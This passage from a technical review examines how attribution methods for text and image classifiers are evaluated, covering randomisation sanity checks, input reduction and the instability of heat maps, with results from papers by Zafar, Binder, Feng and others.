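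For each pair of models, they then compared the 25% of tokens that a method ranked highest in one model with the top 25% in the other, using only texts on which both models gave the same answer. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both top sets divided by the number in at least one. If two models share five of their top six tokens, the similarity is 5/7, or 71%. Two random rankings would score about 14%. The table shows the averages over the 16 combinations, in percent. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that replaces random groups of tokens with the unknown-word token, so it belongs with the erasure methods.

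| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

A trained model's top words by gradient norm resembled an untrained model's as closely as another trained model's. With KernelSHAP, the two comparisons gave clearly different results. Both trained models classified a short review praising "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but the gradient norm ranked "substance" and "coloring" among the top words for one and "heart" and "suspense" for the other. Their top sets had only two of six tokens in common.

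The KernelSHAP figure of 65% suggests that the two trained models were less alike than Zafar and colleagues thought. They considered the models almost functionally equivalent and so expected identical scores. KernelSHAP uses only a model's outputs on texts with missing words. If two models gave the same outputs on all such texts, their KernelSHAP scores could differ only through random sampling. So the models probably agreed on whole reviews and disagreed on reviews with missing words, as one would expect if each had learned to rely on somewhat different words. Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as a possible cause, since a review often contains several words of praise. If the models did differ in this way, their different scores may be accurate.

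Zafar and colleagues also measured what percentage of a text's tokens they had to replace, starting with the highest-ranked, to change the model's answer. For the trained BERT model on short film reviews, this took 61% of the tokens in random order, 50% in order of gradient norm and 22% in KernelSHAP's order. For the untrained model, it took 49%, 42% and 26%. The methods therefore beat random order even on an untrained model. It seems mistaken to count this as a failure, as Zafar and colleagues do, because a network with random top layers still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful method should find those words. Developers can instead use the comparison to see how much of a good removal score is unrelated to what the classifier learned.

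Gradient×input, the score that Jain and Wallace used, did no better than random order here. Averaged over the 16 trained models, the answer changed after 62% of the tokens in either order, compared with 48% for the gradient norm and 27% for KernelSHAP. Zafar and colleagues therefore used the gradient norm in their other tests. The result fits the planted-cue experiments, in which gradient×input worked on LSTMs and failed on BERT.

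### Objections to randomisation tests

Correct heat maps for a trained and an untrained network may look similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. If an untrained network responds to the digit at all, a correct heat map will highlight it, just as it would for a trained network. The similarity then comes from the pictures, so it can't be used to judge the method.

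Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks without this problem. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered, and both gave visibly different maps for an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer plain gradients, and suspect that the check is too weak to separate existing methods. Their evidence consists largely of example heat maps judged by eye. It shows that guided backpropagation depends on the model in some settings. The method still failed to reveal random weights in a classifier of ordinary photographs, where a developer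 might well need it to.

Noise is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the test to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that the usual measure of similarity between images gives very low values for statistically unrelated heat maps. A method that ignored the model and generated random scores would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the model's weights. In Zafar and colleagues' comparison, random scores would have a similarity of about 14% between the trained and untrained models, which would rank them above KernelSHAP, at 29%.

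Binder and colleagues think that noise explains part of the success of plain gradients, which vary erratically in deep networks. They compared the weight test with a removal test on 1,000 photographs, in which they replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than plain gradients, gradient×input and integrated gradients in the weight test, but clearly better in the removal test. Binder and colleagues admit that removal tests have their own faults, but researchers can at least use them to test the trained model they want to explain.

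They also show that randomising a network from the top leaves much of its behaviour intact. The network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $g$ is the randomised layers and $\phi$ is everything below them. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some feature of the input, the output can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful method has to give that feature a low score both before and after randomisation. Features that produce large values in $\phi$ also tend to stay important. Suppose that a random layer combines two groups with the same number of values, and the values in one group are five times as large as those in the other. By a theorem in the paper, when the group of large values raises the output, the group of small values raises it by more only about 6% of the time.

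This argument undercuts the striking similarity of 69% for the gradient norm on text. The "untrained" classifiers kept the whole transformer from the trained ones, and only the small layers on top were random. If $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the transformer's pooled output with respect to token $t$'s embedding, and $v$ is the gradient of the final output with respect to that pooled output, then

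$$\nabla_{e_t} f = J_t^{\top} v$$

Randomising the top layers changes $v$ but not $J_t$. If the transformer is very sensitive to a token, that token will usually have a large gradient norm whatever $v$ is, and both classifiers really are sensitive to it. KernelSHAP scores have signs, so a word can fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom when the new layers reverse its effect. This may partly explain why KernelSHAP does better.

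The sign matters on images too. In a note cited by Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, reply to an earlier paper by Adebayo and others. They say that integrated gradients pass the weight test if the scores keep their signs. Binder and colleagues also cite *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) for the finding that results vary with the model and the task. Even the choice of random weights can matter. In *More Than Words* (2021), which also compares trained with untrained text classifiers, five untrained versions of one two-class model had accuracies from 6% to 71%.

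Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to ask whether scrambled weights change the scores at all. Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair it instead. One repair averages over noisy samples to reduce the influence of noise on the result. The other drops the comparison of heat maps and measures how much more complex a heat map becomes when all the weights are random. If $\xi$ is the complexity of a map, $\Phi(x, f)$ the map for the trained model and $\Phi(x, f_R)$ the map for the random one, the score, as it appears in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), is

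$$\frac{\xi(\Phi(x, f_R)) - \xi(\Phi(x, f))}{\xi(\Phi(x, f))}$$

Complexity here means entropy, which is low when most scores are nearly equal and high when they spread evenly over many values. Random scores are about equally complex for the trained and random models, so they get roughly zero instead of a top mark, and so does an edge detector. Hedström et al. report that the repaired tests are more reliable. However, the complexity version assumes that a trained model's true explanation is simpler than a random model's. A classifier that learned to weigh many words in a long review could be an exception.

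### Removing the least important words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, looked at the words that attribution methods rank lowest. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word from a text and rescores the rest, for as long as the model's answer stays the same. Intuitively, only the important words should remain. They ranked words by gradient×input because it selected the same words for removal as exact leave-one-out scores. They ran a beam search over the few lowest-ranked words at each step to find the shortest remainder.

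They tested three models, none of them a transformer, on questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), questions about a picture (VQA) and the sentence pairs of SNLI. They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. On average, 2.3 words remained on SQuAD and VQA, and 1.5 on SNLI. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. For example, the SQuAD model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was shortened to "did".

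For each task, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples that the models answered correctly both before and after reduction. They gave the original and reduced versions to separate groups of crowdworkers. The table shows the crowdworkers' accuracy in percent (F1 score for SQuAD). The last column is for models that Feng and colleagues trained further.

| Task | Full text | Reduced text | Reduced text, after further training |
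|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

Feng and colleagues asked other crowdworkers to compare each reduced text with one of the same length made by removing words at random. They preferred the reduced text only about half the time, so the remaining words looked almost arbitrary.

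Jain and Wallace cite this paper when they concede that gradient and erasure scores are not enough to interpret a neural model. The words left after reduction were not the ones that the methods had ranked highest on the full text, so the highest-ranked words could also be removed without changing the model's answer. Someone who sees those words shown dark on a heat map will suppose that the answer depends on them and not on the pale ones.

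This could mean that the scores are wrong, and they certainly are wrong as predictions of what happens when many words are removed. Feng and colleagues favour another reading, that the scores are right about a model that behaves strangely. In their example, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the paragraph says where each of two teams practised. "Broncos" was the first word removed. Without it nobody could tell which team the question meant, but the model's answer stayed the same and its confidence hardly changed. The low score for "Broncos" was accurate, and a developer would want to know that the model was ignoring the team's name.

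Two further results support the second reading. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced SNLI examples to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, so these predictions were not merely an oddity of one network. They also trained the original models further, rewarding them for spreading their probability evenly over the possible answers on reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed about the same, but input reduction now stopped earlier, leaving an average of 5.0 words on SQuAD, 2.9 on VQA and 2.2 on SNLI. The question about Tesla was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". The scoring method had not changed, so the more sensible remainders must have come from the change in the models. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

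Neither reading makes "did" an explanation of the original answer. The search tried many removals and kept the shortest text that preserved the answer. That text may trigger the answer for reasons that played no part when the model read the full question. The crowdworkers' confusion isn't evidence against the scores either, since a faithful explanation of a strange model should look strange. Input reduction works best as a tool for finding faults in models. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) uses it with exact leave-one-out scores to look for the causes of a sentiment classifier's errors, and repeats Feng and colleagues' warning that the model's confidence must be meaningful on texts it has never seen.

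### Scores that move when the answer does not

Feng and colleagues also noticed that heat maps could change drastically when a single word was removed. One question asked which company had won a free advertisement through a QuickBooks contest. At the second step, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score in the question and "QuickBooks" the lowest. When they removed "QuickBooks", the model's answer stayed the same, but "advertisement" now had the lowest score. A user who saw both heat maps would probably conclude that the method was unreliable.

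For exact leave-one-out scores, this conclusion would be wrong. Let $s_i$ be the score of word $i$ and $s_i'$ its score after someone removes word $j$. Let $s_j$ be the score of word $j$ and $s_j'$ its score in the text without word $i$. The definition of the score gives

$$s_i - s_i' = s_j - s_j'$$

because both sides equal $f(x) - f(x_{-i}) - f(x_{-j}) + f(x_{-i,-j})$, the interaction between the two words. Suppose that "QuickBooks" had a score of zero and that the score of "advertisement" fell by 0.4 when "QuickBooks" disappeared. Then, in the question without "advertisement", "QuickBooks" must have a score of −0.4, so its presence there lowers the model's confidence in the answer by 0.4. The shift in the heat map is a fact about the model, which anyone could confirm by running it on the four versions of the question.

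Swapping a word can have the same effect. For the classifier that looks for "dull" or "tedious", leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0 in "a dull and tedious film". Replacing "tedious" with "long" leaves the answer "negative" but raises the score of "dull" from 0 to 1. The score should rise, because the answer now depends on "dull" alone. A test that penalised every change in the scores would therefore penalise leave-one-out for a correct result. Paraphrases make the comparison harder still, since a paraphrase may share few words with the original and gives the model different words to rely on.

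A gradient can change sharply even when the model's output barely changes. If a swap moves the embeddings by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes by about $\nabla f \cdot \delta$ and the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The second change can be large when the first is small, as on a surface with fine ripples, and those ripples may lie between embeddings, where no word falls. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. They mention that Ghorbani and colleagues had already exploited it on images by searching for small alterations that changed the heat map but not the prediction. Someone who controls a model can also alter its gradients while keeping its predictions nearly the same.

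An experimenter can separate the two causes by removing the same words from both versions of a text and measuring the effects. If the effects of removal changed along with the gradient scores, the model treats the two texts differently and the scores should have changed. If only the gradient scores changed, they are a poor guide to the effects of removing words, at least for those texts. This check doesn't require knowing which words the model relied on, and for that reason it can't identify them.

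*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet, whereas *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among measures of fidelity. The textbook's description is safer. A method could first check whether a model classifies film reviews accurately, then score each word from a dictionary of sentiment terms if it does, or assign random numbers if it doesn't. Scrambling the model's weights would change the scores completely. Two accurate models with different random starts would get identical scores, and swapping one word would leave the scores of the others unchanged. Removing the lowest-scoring words first would usually leave text that makes sense to a reader. The method would therefore pass every test in this family without examining which words the model used.
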